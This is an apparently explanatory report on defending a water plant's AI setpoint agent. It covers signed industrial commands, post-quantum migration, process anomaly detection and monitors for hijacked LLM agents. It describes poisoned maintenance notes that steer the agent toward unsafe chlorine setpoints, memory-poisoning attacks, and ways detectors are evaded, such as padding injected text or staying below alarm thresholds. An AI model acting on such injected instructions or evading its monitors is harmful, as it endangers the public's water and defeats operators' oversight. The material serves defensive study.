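The researchers should use both fixed attack sequences and attacks run by live models. A fixed sequence, repeated exactly, would make the layouts easy to compare, but it would stop at the first blocked path, where a live model could look for another route. ALOHA, an AI system from the US national laboratory PNNL, can repeat attacks against a simulated plant and adapt them to its equipment (PNNL, 2026). In a test on a simulated water treatment plant, defending against an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours with ALOHA. PNNL says that most systems would have needed weeks just to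 reconstruct the attack.

Thirty runs for each layout, with and without defenders, would make 180 runs. The defenders' time would probably be the largest cost.

In a separate set of runs, the attacker should control no machine and have permission only to file a maintenance note. If the earlier reasoning is right, zones will not affect whether the agent proposes a plausible but harmful setpoint or whether the proposal reaches the PLC. The researchers should also count the legitimate requests that each layout blocks. If a new firewall rule stops operators from raising the chlorine on a hot evening, they will ask for an exception, which would give an intruder another path to try.

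## Whether signed and encrypted commands protect the process

Network zones limit which machines can reach the water plant's PLC, but the old PLC accepts commands from any machine that reaches it. A PLC that checked each command cryptographically could reject commands from a contractor's laptop on its own network, because the laptop would not have a valid key. But a hijacked agent signs its commands with a valid key, so they would pass the same check.

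### Four kinds of protection

A secure channel can offer four separate protections. Confidentiality keeps outsiders from reading a message. Integrity lets the receiver detect any change to it. Sender authentication shows whose key produced it. Freshness shows that the message is new and not a replay of an old one.

For a chlorine setpoint, keeping the command secret matters less than preventing someone from forging, changing or repeating it. Encryption alone doesn't prevent these attacks. With some encryption methods, an attacker can alter a message without reading it, and anyone who has recorded an encrypted message can send it again.

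Engineers use two main tools to check a message's integrity and authenticate its sender. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short value computed from the message and a secret key that both sides share. A digital signature is made with the sender's private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. MACs are faster, so they suit live connections, while signatures suit messages that are stored or relayed through other parties. Industrial documents often call both "signing".

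The receiver also has to check whose public key it has. It does this with a certificate, a file in which a trusted certificate authority confirms, with its own signature, that the key belongs to a named device.

### One setpoint from the agent to the PLC

Suppose the plant has replaced its old PLC with one that supports Modbus over TLS, the security protocol behind HTTPS. At seven on a hot evening, the agent proposes raising the setpoint from 1.3 to 1.4.

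1. The proposal tool fills in the form: chlorine setpoint, 1.4, proposal number 5071, valid until 19:10. The credential store signs the form with the agent's private key.
2. The tool leaves the form on the jump host, and the command gateway collects it. HTTPS protects both trips but not the wait in between, which is why the form needs its own signature.
3. The command gateway checks the signature with the agent's public key. It also checks that the number is higher than the last one it accepted and that the form has not expired. Then it applies its limits to the value.
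4. The command gateway connects to the PLC, and each sends the other a certificate. Each checks that the plant's certificate authority signed it and that it is still in date. Each also proves that it holds the matching private key, since anyone can copy a certificate.
5. The two agree on secret keys for this session only.
6. The command gateway sends the command with a MAC computed from the session key, the command and a running count of messages.
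7. The PLC computes the MAC again from the command it received and its own count. If the values match, and the command gateway has permission to write this setpoint, the PLC accepts 1.4.

Suppose an attacker wants to change the setpoint to 0.6, which is reasonable on a cold February night but dangerous in July.

| Attack | On the way to the command gateway | On the way to the PLC |
|---|---|---|
| Forged: the attacker writes a new command for 0.6 | The form has no valid signature from the agent's key | Without a certificate and its private key the attacker can't open a session, and without the session key can't compute the MAC |
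| Altered: the attacker changes 1.4 to 0.6 in transit | The signature no longer matches the form | The MAC no longer matches, and the PLC ends the session |
| Replayed: the attacker resends a genuine command for 0.6 recorded in February | The proposal number is too low and the form has expired | The February session's keys no longer work; within a single session, the count would be wrong |

These checks can reject corrupted messages but can't ensure that genuine ones arrive, so an attacker who corrupts every message can keep the setpoint at 1.3 all evening. An attacker could also delay a genuine command for hours. The count won't reveal the delay if messages still arrive in order, so the PLC should close any session that goes silent for more than a few seconds. The expiry time on the form is reliable only if the command gateway's clock is accurate.

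The certificate authority is a more attractive target than any single message. An intruder who controls it can issue a valid certificate to any laptop, so the plant should keep the authority's signing key on a machine that is normally offline.

### Secure versions of industrial protocols

Four common industrial protocols have secure versions, and they differ mainly in whether they encrypt and in how they prove freshness.

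| Secure version | Where the protocol is common | How it protects messages | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPC UA security | Newer equipment, and links between systems from different makers | Certificates for both programs, then a MAC and sequence number on each message; users can log in separately | Optional |
| Modbus over TLS | Older and simpler devices in almost every industry | Certificates for both devices, which can also state the sender's role; TLS protects the ordinary Modbus message | Normally on |
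| DNP3 Secure Authentication | Electricity and water utilities, often over long-distance links | The device answers a critical command with a random challenge, and the sender must return a MAC computed from it | None in version 5 |
| CIP Security | Factory equipment on EtherNet/IP networks | TLS, or a related protocol for traffic that can't wait for lost packets; certificates or shared keys | Optional |

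The challenge in DNP3 works without certificates or synchronised clocks. A recording from February fails when replayed in July because it contains the answer to an old challenge. The method requires an extra exchange of messages before the device acts.

All four base protocols are widely used, but their secure versions are much less so, though reliable adoption figures are hard to find. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes CISA as saying that secure versions of industrial protocols have been available for over two decades. CISA's April 2026 guide adds that where equipment has the secure features, they are often switched off to simplify integration or keep older devices working.

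CISA interviewed owners and operators, with help from equipment makers and standards bodies, to identify the barriers to secure OT communication. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026) summarises the project for the water sector. The burden on operators seems to be a bigger problem than the cryptography. Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026) reports that operators bear the cost, complexity and operational risk long after the standards are written. A waterworks has to issue certificates, renew them, and find a time when a failed change won't interrupt treatment, and none of this work improves the water.

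### Shielding an older device

The plant's actual PLC is too old to support signed or encrypted commands. For such devices, CISA's guide recommends a TLS gateway, a small computer that handles encryption and authentication for them. It only verifies who is connecting; a separate machine, the command gateway, checks whether a setpoint is acceptable.

At the water plant, the command gateway would open a TLS session with the TLS gateway, which would check the certificate and MAC and pass the plain Modbus command to the PLC. The PLC would need no new software. Richard Groome of the security company e2e-assure told Industrial News that many sites cannot retrofit cryptography safely, so for them a separate gateway may be the only realistic alternative to buying a new controller.

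Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* notes that this arrangement, which engineers call wrapping, protects nothing beyond the gateway's coverage. On the last stretch of cable, between the gateway and the PLC, the PLC still accepts commands from any sender. If that stretch is half a metre long and inside a locked cabinet, with one plug at each end, an attacker has to open the cabinet. If the TLS gateway is at the far end of the building and connects to six PLCs through a network switch, any infected machine on that switch can still send them commands.

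The operator's screen and the historian also connect to the PLC. The screen should go through the TLS gateway with its own certificate, because it can write setpoints and leaving it on the unprotected side would undo much of the protection. Engineers may be tempted to leave both machines there because they already work.

### Delay and the control loop

Engineers worry that cryptography will slow a time-sensitive control loop. The effect depends on which operations the device performs and how often. The certificate check is slow but happens once per session. After that, each message needs only a MAC and perhaps encryption with a shared key, which take far less computing.

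*Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for ML-DSA, a newer signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. On a desktop processor, signing took less than 0.3 milliseconds and checking a signature took less than 0.1. On a controller a thousand times slower, signing would still take less than 0.3 seconds, which hardly matters for a setpoint that changes once an hour. The PLC would have plenty of time to check signed readings from an analyser even if they arrived every five seconds.

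A motor drive that needs a new command every few milliseconds has no such spare time. It would have to open its session in advance and rely on fast MACs, and some older drives could not do even that. Żarski and colleagues timed isolated operations and did not measure a complete handshake (the opening exchange that sets up a session) or any industrial controller. An operator therefore has to time the real device under its heaviest load before using it in a fast control loop.

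### Signing first, or encryption too

CISA's April guide treats signing as the usual priority inside the control network. Encryption adds delay and complexity, and it protects confidentiality, the least important of the four properties in OT. The guide also notes that an expired certificate need not stop messages if they are left unencrypted.

Suppose the command gateway's certificate expires at midnight on a hot Saturday. With ordinary TLS, the PLC rejects the next session, so nobody can change the setpoint over the network. The PLC keeps dosing at the old value, which may be too low by morning. With signed but readable messages, the PLC can still read the command, detect that the certificate expired a few hours ago, raise an alarm and carry on.

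This advantage depends on the rule for handling failures, because a PLC that strictly rejects expired certificates will reject signed messages as well as encrypted ones. The rule can also be too lenient. Accepting a correct signature from a recently expired certificate is a modest risk, since an attacker would still need the private key, but accepting unsigned messages would let the contractor's laptop back in. The plant should accept expired certificates only for a fixed number of days, reject unsigned messages, and replace certificates well before they expire. The local operator screen should also keep a way to change the dose that doesn't depend on certificates.

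Those who favour more encryption argue that readable traffic helps an attacker prepare. Modbus messages contain the addresses and function codes that show which setting controls the chlorine and how to write to it. An intruder who records them for a week can learn much of what a stolen engineering document would contain. CISA partly agrees. Its guide suggests that operators who encrypt focus on addresses and function codes, because the constantly changing process values are often less sensitive and not worth the processing power on a limited device. However, few protocols let an engineer encrypt only part of a message, so this advice is hard to follow.

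There is less disagreement about encryption at the edge of the control network. CISA asks operators to require it for data flowing in or out, especially over telephone companies' lines between sites and vendors' remote connections. Outsiders run much of the equipment on those routes, and an expired certificate there is less likely to affect the pump directly. The water plant would therefore encrypt the link between the jump host and the command gateway, and could leave traffic inside the control zone signed but readable. OPC UA, CIP Security and DNP3 all allow signing without encryption. TLS normally encrypts, but it has integrity-only options that some industrial products support.

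### Monitors that can no longer read

Readable traffic also helps defenders. Many plants watch their networks with passive taps, which copy messages to a monitoring computer without slowing them or touching the controllers. If someone sends a stop command to the dosing pump, the monitor can read the function code and raise an alarm. Once TLS encrypts the message, the monitor can still see which machines communicate, when, and how much they send, but it can't distinguish a routine reading from an order to stop.

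The simplest remedy is to sign commands without encrypting them inside the control zone. Where encryption is necessary, engineers can put a listen-only tap on the short cable between the TLS gateway and the old PLC, where messages travel unencrypted. Alternatively, the command gateway can send the monitor a copy of each command it issues, but a compromised gateway could send a false copy, whereas the tap would record what actually reached the PLC.

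The plant could also give the monitor the session keys. Modern TLS uses temporary keys for each session, so a copy of the PLC's permanent private key isn't enough. One of the two machines has to export the temporary keys continuously. The traffic stays encrypted against outsiders, but the monitor becomes a valuable target. Depending on the protocol, an intruder who steals the keys during a live session may be able to forge commands as well as read them. That risk seems too great to accept just to let the monitor read one chlorine setpoint.

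### A harmful command with a valid signature

Cryptography does not stop the poisoned maintenance note that gets past credential checks and firewalls, even when every cryptographic check works correctly. The credential store signs the agent's proposal of 1.2, and the command gateway finds a valid signature, a new number and a form that has not expired. If 1.2 is within its limits, the PLC accepts the command.

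CISA and ASD's ACSC make the same distinction in their guidance on AI in OT. They say that encryption, access control and auditing still apply to AI systems, and that prompt injection adds to the traditional risks. A signature shows which key approved a message, but not why the agent chose the value in it or whether a contractor's note suggested that value.

The same limit applies when an intruder takes over a machine that can use a key. An intruder on the proposal tool's server, for instance, can have the credential store sign anything. In Booz Allen's test plant, the supervisory gateway had open authenticated sessions, so anyone who controlled it would not have needed to break any cryptography.

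Sensors have the same weakness. If someone tampers with a chlorine analyser, it will still sign its false readings, and a PLC that accepts signed readings will act on them.

A second signature can help in a few cases. The command gateway could require one from the operator's key, stored on a card, for any setpoint outside the usual range for the season. A hijacked agent could not produce that signature, although it might persuade the operator to sign. For proposed setpoints inside the range, the plant depends on the gateway's limits and on somebody noticing that the chlorine is falling.

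### Cryptography for equipment that lasts decades

Most certificates today use RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. A large enough quantum computer could work out a private key from the public key, letting the computer's operator sign commands as the command gateway, but no such machine exists. Żarski and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than a million physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) could break a standard RSA key in under a week. Current devices have hundreds to a few thousand qubits.

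The danger quantum computers pose to OT is mostly forgery. An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it in ten years, but a chlorine reading from 2026 will be of little use by then. CISA's *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024) lists more serious possibilities, such as altering commands between devices almost undetected or installing malicious software that passes a controller's start-up checks. CISA also expects OT to be among the last places to adopt post-quantum cryptography, because of slow software updates, long hardware lifetimes and strict safety procedures.

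The timetable is tight for equipment bought today. Żarski and colleagues report that high-risk uses should change over by the end of 2030 under the European Union's roadmap, and that NIST's draft guidance would disallow RSA and elliptic-curve schemes after 2035. A PLC that the water plant installs in 2026 and keeps for 15 years will still be running in 2041, after both dates.

AI has made the choice of replacement less settled. NIST's main new standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rest on hard problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic shared a quantum attack on some problems of this kind. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack needs far more computation against the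 NIST standards than the best earlier attacks do. It would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations to break even the smallest versions.

The group expects the attack to improve, but says it is unclear whether improvements will make the standards easier to break in practice. It still recommends continuing the move, since a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results, remained confident in its standards and wanted organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with high-risk systems.

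That advice is harder to follow on a slow radio link than in an office. Żarski and colleagues calculate that ML-DSA-44, the smallest version, adds about 9.9 kilobytes to a handshake for two certificates and a signature, against roughly 350 bytes for a common elliptic-curve method. The review group recommends the highest security level each application can support, and by the same calculation ML-DSA-87, the largest version, would add about 19 kilobytes. On a link of 9,600 bits per second, a pumping station would need about 0.3 seconds to send the elliptic-curve data, 8 seconds for ML-DSA-44 and 16 for ML-DSA-87. If both ends present certificates, those times double. An operator can tolerate that delay once a day, but not if the radio drops the session every few minutes.

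Such a station may do better with secret keys shared in advance, which quantum computers threaten far less. Żarski and colleagues suggest this for constrained devices, with post-quantum cryptography starting at the gateway. DNP3 Secure Authentication already uses shared keys for its routine MACs. The drawback is that somebody has to deliver a different key to each station and replace it if it leaks.

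For controllers that can't be upgraded, Żarski and colleagues propose a gateway that supports post-quantum methods. At the water plant, this could be the same TLS gateway as before, with the last stretch to the controller still exposed. Its main advantage is that engineers can replace it without touching the dosing program. If they use a hybrid of an old and a new method for agreeing on keys, an attacker has to break both.

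Firmware, the permanent software inside a device, is harder to fix later. A controller may check each firmware update with a public key and signature method built in at the factory. NSA (2026) warned in December that such mechanisms may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime and could force costly replacement. The warning was for owners of US national security systems, but a waterworks buying a PLC faces the same problem. Hash-based signatures suit firmware well because they rest on different mathematics from lattices. They are large and can be slow to create, but a manufacturer rarely signs firmware.

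NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines crypto agility as the ability to replace algorithms while keeping security and operations intact. In July 2026 the designers of HAWK, a lattice-based signature method that had passed two rounds of NIST's evaluation, withdrew it after a new attack. No software update could have safely fixed a PLC with HAWK built into its start-up check. The plant's purchasing contract should therefore specify spare memory and processing power, and a tested way to change the algorithm.

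*Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) lists the NSA advisory's six steps for industrial readers. The first is to inventory where an organisation uses cryptography. The water plant's inventory would be short, perhaps the remote access link, the certificate authority, the two gateways and the firmware checks. The last step covers systems that nobody can upgrade, for which the advisory recommends live detection of the remaining weak cryptography. The plant would therefore keep the old PLC in service and monitor it.

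## Whether unusual behaviour reveals a compromised agent

A hijacked agent may hold a valid key, use a permitted path and propose a setpoint within the gateway's limits, yet still behave differently from an uncompromised one. Monitoring software can look for signs of this in the network traffic, the physical process, and the agent's tool calls, data access and timing. Industrial equipment does much the same thing every day, so an odd command or reading tends to stand out. An LLM agent's behaviour varies far more, which makes an odd session harder to interpret.

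### Baselines and specifications

CISA's April 2026 guide describes two ways to define unusual behaviour. Baseline detection learns normal behaviour from past data and flags departures from it. Specification detection flags anything outside a written description of allowed behaviour.

At the water plant, a baseline tool might monitor the control network for a month and learn that the historian only reads from the dosing PLC. If the historian then wrote a setpoint, the tool would raise an alarm, even though nobody had written a rule about it. But if nobody cleaned the filters during that month, the first cleaning afterwards will look like an attack, and if an intruder was already active, the tool will have learned to treat their traffic as normal. CISA therefore asks for learning periods that cover every operating mode.

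A specification for the same network could start from the plant's list of conduits and its read and write rights. It works from the first day, and each alarm identifies the broken rule, but it covers only what the engineers thought of. It combines well with a learned baseline. Even for a plant that has one, CISA suggests fixed rules for rare, serious commands, such as those that disable a component or switch the primary controller.

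Both methods benefit because industrial traffic is repetitive. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, recorded more than 200 gigabytes of traffic at a large US water utility with over 100 PLCs. Of the signals they extracted, 91.5 per cent were constant, 5.3 per cent moved between discrete values and 3.2 per cent varied continuously. The central computer sent the PLCs only three types of command, so a fourth type would have stood out.

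Message timing can also reveal forged commands. If a contractor's laptop sends commands while posing as the command gateway, and the real gateway keeps working, the PLC receives messages more often than usual. CISA recommends monitoring the intervals between messages where communication is not secure. This method doesn't require reading the messages, so it also works when they are encrypted.

Traffic monitoring is weakest against an intruder who uses the plant's own tools in ordinary ways. A setpoint written from the operator's screen looks the same in the traffic whoever enters it, so the first sign of an intrusion may be a change in the chlorine level.

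### Comparing the process with a prediction

Water and chemicals follow physical laws, so software can predict what a sensor should read. If an intake valve opens, for instance, the tank level should rise. The residual is the difference between the measured and predicted values. At the water plant, a model might predict the chlorine level from the pump speed, water flow and temperature. If it predicts 1.20 milligrams per litre and the analyser reads 1.26, the residual is 0.06.

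The simplest test raises an alarm when a single residual is too large. It misses small errors that persist, which a cumulative-sum detector (CUSUM) can catch by adding them up:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + |r(t)| − d)

Here r(t) is the residual at step t, and d is an allowance for ordinary noise. The running total S starts at zero and cannot fall below it. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold T, then resets S to zero.

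Suppose the plant measures residuals in tenths of a milligram per litre, with d = 0.5 and T = 5. A constant residual of 0.6 adds 0.1 to S at each step. S is exactly 5 after 50 steps, and the alarm goes off at step 51. A constant residual of 0.5 adds nothing to S, so it never triggers the alarm.

Whether 51 steps is fast enough depends on the interval between readings. With one reading a minute, the alarm comes after 51 minutes, and the water that left the doser when the fault began will stay in the tank for about three more hours. With one reading every five minutes, the alarm comes after four and a quarter hours, and by then that water has reached the first household.

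Lowering d or T makes the detector faster but produces more false alarms. In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) derived a way to tune a CUSUM detector for a chosen false-alarm rate. They also calculated the most harm that certain kinds of attack could do without setting it off, using a simulated chemical reactor as their example. This maximum matters more than the false-alarm rate to an operator who expects the attacker to know about the detector.

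### Slow manipulation

Urbina and colleagues ran their physical experiments on SWaT, a room-sized water treatment plant built for research in Singapore. In one experiment, they made an acid pump ignore commands to switch off while reporting that it had switched off. The cumulative test detected this, but the single-reading test did not.

Urbina and colleagues then assumed a much stronger attacker, who knew the model, the test and the threshold and always stayed just below the threshold. The detection rate for such an attacker is zero by definition, so they instead measured how far the attacker could push the process in a given time and compared this with the average time between false alarms.

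One attack made a tank's level sensor read too low. The PLC closed the inlet when the reported level reached 0.8 metres, and the tank overflowed at 1.1, so the attacker had to make the reading 0.3 metres too low. With the single-reading test, the tank could overflow unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. The cumulative test could prevent a spill with one false alarm every 170 minutes on average. The researchers considered that rate tolerable, but it comes to eight or nine false alarms a day, which may be too many for a small waterworks.

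In an attack on the water's acidity, no detection model could keep the pH above 5 indefinitely. The attacker got it below 5 in under three minutes against a simple linear model, but needed more than five minutes against a more accurate nonlinear one, which left more time for somebody to act.

If a model predicts each reading from the one before, an attacker can shift the reading by d at every step, and the shifts accumulate. With the water plant's settings, a false shift of 0.05 milligrams per litre each minute would add up to 0.6 milligrams per litre after 12 minutes without raising an alarm. A model based on pump speed, flow and temperature would detect this, because the false reading would move steadily away from a prediction that does not depend on it. At the US utility, Urbina and colleagues found that a model of two closely related signals limited an attacker who controlled only one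 of them more than a model of a single signal did.

An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can keep the residual near zero while driving the process to any state they choose. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and became public in 2010, is the best-known real attack to use false readings. Part of its code recorded normal sensor values and replayed them during an attack, so the equipment appeared to be running normally. A detector that received only the replayed values would have found nothing abnormal.

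This is the main argument for an independent sensor. The water plant already has a second chlorine analyser, which has no network connection and serves the safety relay. Engineers could send its readings to the monitoring computer through a separate one-way link, so that an intruder could not use the link to reach the relay. If the two analysers disagree, the monitor cannot determine which is wrong, but the operator can find out by testing the water by hand.

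### When the process behaves but the setpoint is wrong

A harmful setpoint from the agent may produce no residual. If the agent lowers the setpoint to 0.5, the PLC doses for 0.5 and the analyser reads 0.5, as the physical model predicts. This kind of process monitoring detects equipment that is broken or reports false readings, but detecting a bad decision requires a prediction of the decision itself.

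The printed table of seasonal setpoints could provide one. Suppose it gives 1.4 for a hot evening, and a poisoned note makes the agent lower the setpoint by 0.1 an hour from seven o'clock, which the gateway's range and hourly limit both allow. A CUSUM detector with the same settings would compare the agent's proposals with the table, again in tenths:

| Time | Proposal | Table value | Difference, in tenths | Running total S |
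|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19:00 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 20:00 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3 | 4.0 |
| 21:00 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 4 | 7.5: alarm |

The alarm goes off at nine, five hours before the setpoint would have reached 0.5. But the agent is meant to find better setpoints than the table's, and with d at 0.5, an honest agent that stayed 0.1 above the table would set off the alarm after 11 hours. If the engineers raise d to 1.5, the agent can differ from the table by 0.15 indefinitely without setting off the alarm, and the alarm in the example goes off at ten. An attacker gets the same allowance, so the engineers have to choose one that would be safe even if an attacker used all of it.

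### Why high scores on SWaT can mislead

Researchers also use recorded SWaT data to compare machine-learning detectors. *Position* (2024), a critique of research on time-series anomaly detection, lists the dataset as having readings from 51 sensors, with attacks making up more than a tenth of the test data. That share is probably much higher than in a real plant.

Many published scores rely on point adjustment, a rule that counts every moment of an attack as detected if the detector flags any moment within it. The rule inflates the scores of detectors that guess, although it reflects the fact that an operator needs only one alarm.

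Point adjustment is a scoring rule that counts every second of an attack as detected if a program flags any one of them. Suppose a recording of 100,000 seconds contains 12 attacks of 1,000 seconds each, and a program flags 1% of the seconds at random. It will almost certainly flag at least one second of every attack, so all 12,000 attack seconds count as detected. It will also flag about 880 of the 88,000 normal seconds. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged seconds that are correct with the share of attack seconds found, is about 0.96 out of 1 with the adjustment and about 0.02 without it.

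In *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021), a random detector beat the study's best overall method on real data from SWaT under point-adjusted scoring. *AnomalyBERT* (2023), which tested a new detector on SWaT, acknowledges that this scoring rule overestimates performance. *Position* calls the rule flawed but still includes the adjusted score for completeness. *Position* also picks each detector's alarm threshold using the test data, which an operator could not do before an attack.

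Newer scoring methods are better, though repeated random attempts can fool some of them. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested them on six benchmarks, not including SWaT. None was easy to fool with a single random attempt, but under one method the best of three random attempts scored within 10 per cent of the best real detector on at least a quarter of the data series.

A high SWaT score is therefore weak evidence that a detector would protect a waterworks. The measure that Urbina and colleagues used is more useful because it lets an operator compare the possible damage with the number of false alarms staff would have to handle.

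### What is normal for an agent

A monitor can record which tools an agent calls and in what order, how much data it requests and how long it takes. In a typical session, the water plant's agent might query the historian copy once, search the maintenance notes once and submit one proposal.

The agent might search the notes three times on a hot evening and not at all the next, because the model's output varies and the notes change. A new model version might also change this behaviour overnight. A strict baseline would raise alarms throughout a heatwave. If engineers relax the baseline to accept three searches, it will also accept a hijacked session with three searches.

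A specification suits this agent better because its job is narrow. The engineers could allow up to five searches and exactly one proposal, and require the agent to fetch fresh readings first. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a more elaborate version, which checks that an agent's tool calls follow the expected order and that they make sense together. At the water plant, a request to lower the chlorine straight after readings that call for more would fail the second check. The method requires labelled templates for each scenario, according to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026). That is probably manageable for an agent with three tools, but much harder for a general office assistant.

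A poisoned note that changes only the proposed number may not break either kind of rule. Attacks through the agent's memory are even harder to detect. Chu warns that they may produce no detectable anomaly, either when the attacker plants the false memory or when it takes effect weeks later. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests for attacks that develop across sessions, so the detection rate for these attacks is unknown.

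### One true alarm in a hundred

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one session in 100,000 is compromised, and a detector flags 99 per cent of compromised sessions and 0.1 per cent of honest ones. In 100,000 sessions, it will almost certainly flag the compromised one, but it will also flag about 100 honest ones, so only about one alarm in 100 is correct.

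How much this matters depends on the number of sessions. At one session an hour, the water plant's agent would take more than 11 years to reach 100,000. A hundred false alarms in that time is about nine a year, few enough for an operator to investigate each one properly. A supplier that ran 1,000 such agents would get about 24 false alarms a day, and its staff might soon stop taking them seriously. For this reason, Urbina and colleagues prefer to state the average time between false alarms, which is more informative for staff than a percentage.

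A second check can make it more likely that a confirmed alarm is real. If the operator follows up every alarm with a test that confirms 99 per cent of true alarms and 1 per cent of false ones, about one of the 100 false alarms is confirmed, so roughly half of the confirmed alarms are real. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A hand test of the water fits that assumption fairly well, but a second AI model reading the same session record may not.

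### Tests on hijacked agents

In recent tests on AI agents, most detectors wrongly flagged far more than 0.1 per cent of honest sessions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined 11 earlier evaluations. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test data, and no evaluation varied that share to test detectors when attacks are rare.

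They then ran their own tests on two benchmarks. AgentDrift contains synthetic records of agents doing email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks, and AgentDojo contains recorded runs in office, travel, banking and messaging settings. A simple detector trained on AgentDrift rated an attacked session as more suspicious than an honest one 88 per cent of the time. But if 20 sessions in 1,000 were attacked, it would raise about 203 alarms, and only 15 of them would be correct. A more complex detector that read the sequence of tool calls wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of honest sessions, compared with 19.2 per cent for the simple detector, but it found fewer of the attacks.

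Both detectors relied on recognising the tools' names. When the researchers hid all the names, as if every tool were new, the false-alarm rate rose from 19 to 66 per cent for the simple detector and from 4.5 to 74 per cent for the sequence detector. Training the sequence detector with some of the names missing largely solved the problem. At the water plant, a software update that renamed the three tools could also increase false alarms, so engineers would need to retest the detector after each update.

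The detectors also used some unreliable clues. The simple one relied heavily on the length of tool results, which an attacker can influence. When the researchers lengthened the attacker's planted text, the detector's success rate fell from 77 to 3 per cent, although they did not check whether the longer text would still have hijacked an agent. Two other detectors, which read the full text of each step, wrongly flagged at most 0.1 per cent of AgentDrift's honest sessions, but the researchers attributed this low rate to how the benchmark's makers generated its data. No detector trained on AgentDrift, including these two, did better than chance on AgentDojo. One detector trained and tested on AgentDojo was nearly perfect, but it seems mostly to have recognised that an injection was present, since five stock phrases appeared in almost every attack.

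An existing monitor, AlignmentCheck, did better on unfamiliar data. It uses an LLM to judge whether each of the agent's actions pursues a goal that the user did not set. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the LLM, it flagged 88.3 per cent of hijacked sessions and 3.8 per cent of honest ones on AgentDojo. On AgentDrift, which includes honest sessions designed to look suspicious, it wrongly flagged 31.3 per cent. At the 3.8 per cent rate, the water plant would get about 330 false alarms a year, nearly one a day. If only one session in 100,000 were compromised, there would be about 4,300 false alarms for each true one.

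Other results vary widely. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* cites a detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic records, that flagged 66.7 per cent of benign data.

Neither benchmark that Abbasi and colleagues used includes an agent connected to industrial equipment. A narrow agent with three tools ought to be easier to monitor than an office assistant, but these benchmarks don't measure how much easier. The water plant could measure the false-alarm rate itself by running the detector for several months while the agent had only an advisory role. Staff could estimate how many attacks the detector would miss by filing test notes containing planted instructions, as long as nothing the agent proposed could reach the PLC.

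### From an alarm to a response

An alarm at night is useful only if something happens next. The possible responses differ greatly in what they cost when the alarm turns out to be false:

| Response | At the water plant | Cost of a false alarm | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | The operator on call checks the proposal and tests the water | Some lost time or sleep | Software |
| Reduce rights | The gateway holds the agent's proposals for approval | Slower changes | Software |
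| Disconnect | The gateway refuses the agent, and the setpoint returns to the seasonal value | A less efficient dose | Software for clear rule violations, otherwise the operator |
| Stop | Dosing or the whole plant shuts down | The town may lose its supply | People, apart from the safety system's own trips |

The argument for automatic action is speed. An AI model crossed Booz Allen's test network in about 16 minutes, and an operator asleep at home may need longer to log in. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports on new guidance for critical infrastructure and government agencies facing more AI-driven attacks. In their October 2026 practices, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend deciding in advance how to respond to defined scenarios and building the means to enforce those responses automatically.

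An agent trained at Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology to respond to intruders shows how automation could go wrong. Researchers built a software replica of an industrial network with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. They attacked it repeatedly over 14 days of running time and used the traffic to train the agent (Pogorelec, 2026, *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*).

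Every 30 seconds the agent receives six packet counts and estimates how far an intruder has got. It can then do nothing, reset one supervisory computer, reset one tank process, or reset every machine in the supervisory and control networks at once. A reset reboots the target and changes its credentials and network address, which can briefly interrupt operations.

Packet counts don't show how full a tank is or whether the town will soon need the water. If a burst of legitimate traffic looked like an intrusion, the agent could interrupt a healthy process. An attacker who learned what triggers a reset might also cause one on purpose. A reboot can also destroy evidence that investigators need.

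The best version of the agent performed almost as well as one that could see the whole state of the network, but it relied on a model of the attacker's behaviour, which a real plant would not have. Pogorelec notes that the researchers did not study other networks or types of attack and left operational safety to future work. The system is promising research, but nobody should connect it to a working doser yet. Its running estimate of the probability that an intruder has scanned or taken over each machine could be useful sooner, because displaying those figures would help an operator decide what to disconnect.

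Urbina and colleagues sensibly suggest measuring the effect of a false automatic response as well as the number of false alarms. In earlier work, some of them had a control system ignore its sensors after an apparent attack and rely on predictions instead. They made sure that switching to predictions after a false alarm could never drive the process into an unsafe state.

Disconnecting the water plant's agent can also be safe whether the alarm is true or false, if the setpoint then returns to the seasonal value, an operator has checked the table of seasonal values, and the change goes through the usual limits. Stopping the doser is unsafe if the alarm is false, because it would leave the water undisinfected.

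Shutting down the plant is still sometimes the right response. CISA gives the example of a compromised safety network, where a deliberate shutdown can limit the damage to financial losses. If the intruder has reached only an engineering workstation that has already been disconnected, the operator may reasonably keep the plant running.

### Keeping the agent away from its monitor

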